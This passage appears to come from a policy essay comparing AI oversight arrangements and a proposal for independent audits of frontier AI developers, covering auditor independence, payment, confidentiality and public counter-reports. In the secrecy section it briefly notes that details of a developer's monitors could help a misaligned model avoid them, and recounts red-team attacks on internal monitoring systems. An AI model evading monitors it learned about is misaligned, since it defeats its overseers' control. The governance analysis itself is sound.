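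Under these dates, a company can sign a contract with its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor might apply. The audits have no completion deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the board committee could also review compliance before it has any findings to read. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Accord's terms provide no similar channel for critics.

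| | Hiroshima framework | European code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Any eligible organisation that volunteers | Developers of the most capable models that sign | Teams and auditors at six companies, to a board committee |
| Who may contradict the report? | Nobody has a formal role | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| What may that person see? | What the company publishes | The model, for evaluators, and the full report, for the AI Office | Not specified |
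| Who chooses and pays? | There is no reviewer | The developer appoints the evaluators | The company hires the auditor |
| Does the public see the findings? | There are none | At most in summary | Not required |
| Must the developer answer? | No | Yes, to the AI Office | It must fix problems, but need not reply in public |

### A design for stricter audits

Brundage and colleagues had proposed a much fuller system in January 2026. Auditors would verify a company's own safety claims, a check the Accord's clause leaves out, and judge its practices against its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, since a model available only inside it may still cause harm. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

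How much an auditor sees would depend on the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four levels as the starting point for all developers near the frontier, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At the second level, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. They could see how models work internally, how they are trained, how computing power is allocated and how decisions were recorded, and could interview staff. METR's reviewers saw some of this, but largely what Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show them. Even the second level would not let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so for now the proposal protects better against mistakes than against lies.

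The rules on independence are more specific than those in any of the three existing arrangements. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. They would choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and an auditor would presumably not accept a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's reviews in 2026.

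Payment remains the weak point because the company under audit would pay its auditor until someone adopts an alternative. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore alternatives urgently. Gujarat's central pool is an obvious model, and six companies that already share an industry group could fund a similar pool. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but someone else should set the standards. The proposal calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

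### Secrets, money, people and false comfort

A developer may reasonably fear that an audit will expose its secrets. Describing how its monitors work could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, avoid them, and details of its training could help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that the public can have summaries while auditors and regulators see the details under confidentiality agreements. Some facts, such as how an internal model relates to a public one, need only a short delay before publication. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers.

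Outside access can also make secrets safer. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers likewise found weaknesses in safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had let them examine, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. No confidentiality agreement can remove the risk that an auditor or regulator will find a company's practices alarming, which would embarrass the company, but audits are meant to uncover such practices. A stronger objection to confidential access is that the public must trust the auditor's summary, as readers of METR's reviews had to.

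The six companies in the Accord are among the richest in the world, so cost is a weaker objection for them than for small developers. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk, so that small firms can afford them. Brundage and colleagues propose automating audit procedures where possible and having governments favour audited companies when buying AI. But a cheap audit can be worse value than an expensive one, as Gujarat's old system showed.

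The shortage of auditors is more serious, and money alone will not solve it quickly. The Accord's dates gave six companies 28 days to hire from the same small field. An auditor needs to understand how models behave and how to test a company's records and controls, and Desai points out that people trained in one skill often lack the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their staff for an audit, and propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. Both would take time, and an industry that expands to meet a deadline may fill up with firms that only check paperwork. The companies promised only to hire an auditor by 31 December, so a company that cannot find a good one in time has every reason to hire a poor one.

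A poor audit can also leave readers worse informed than no audit. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 safety reports hide a serious fault and auditors never fail a sound report. A narrow audit finds 5 of the 20 faults, and a deep one finds 16.

| | Reports that pass | Passed reports with a hidden fault | Chance that a passed report hides a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Narrow audit | 95 | 15 | 16% |
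| Deep audit | 84 | 4 | 5% |

The narrow audit provides some information, but a reader who sees only the word "audited" and assumes a deep audit will put the chance of a hidden fault at 5 per cent when it is 16. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this danger by making auditors state the scope and level of assurance of each audit. Findings would also lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, which could happen within days or weeks of the assessment. These labels would help careful readers more than a company's customers, who may read only the announcement that it passed.

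### Where could an outsider send a counter-report?

Suppose three former contractors tell a small non-profit that a developer's biological filters do not work on the platform where they used to rate the model's answers. If the complaint were about a government's police cells, the non-profit could send a shadow report to a treaty body, which could raise the matter in public and expect an answer in the next state report.

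None of the three AI arrangements contains that whole sequence. Under the Hiroshima framework, the non-profit can publish its evidence, but the company does not have to mention it in its next answers. Under the Accord, the non-profit can write to the company's auditor, if it knows who that is, but the auditor has no stated duty to read the letter. The audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues would be much more likely to uncover the missing filters. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for people who do safety research in good faith, which might help the non-profit test the platform. But criticism would still go mainly through the auditors, and the proposal's summary does not include an open right to submit a rival account.

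European law makes partial exceptions. The AI Act lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain to the AI Office about the developer, and lets a panel of independent scientists send the office formal alerts about dangerous models. The non-profit could try to persuade such a company or the panel to take up its evidence, much as campaigners in the Universal Periodic Review have to find a government willing to raise their point. In California it could report a critical safety incident to the state, but the responsible office does not have to review reports from the public.

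The rules similarly lack a duty to answer outsiders' objections publicly. The AI Office can demand information, but the exchange may stay private. Under the Accord, companies have promised to fix the problems their own teams find. This could improve conduct more than a reply to a committee would, but readers might never learn that there was a problem. Anthropic's framework comes closer because each risk report must record where practice departed from the previous report, but it does not require Anthropic to list and answer the objections outsiders raised between reports.

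Adding such a list would take a developer little effort and would not require it to reveal any secrets. The list could attract submissions that are wrong, repetitive or secretly paid for by a competitor, so someone independent would have to choose which ones needed a full answer. Treaty bodies make that choice when they draft their questions to governments. Under the Accord, the outside auditor is the obvious candidate, but a company that can replace its auditor could do so because the auditor picked difficult questions.
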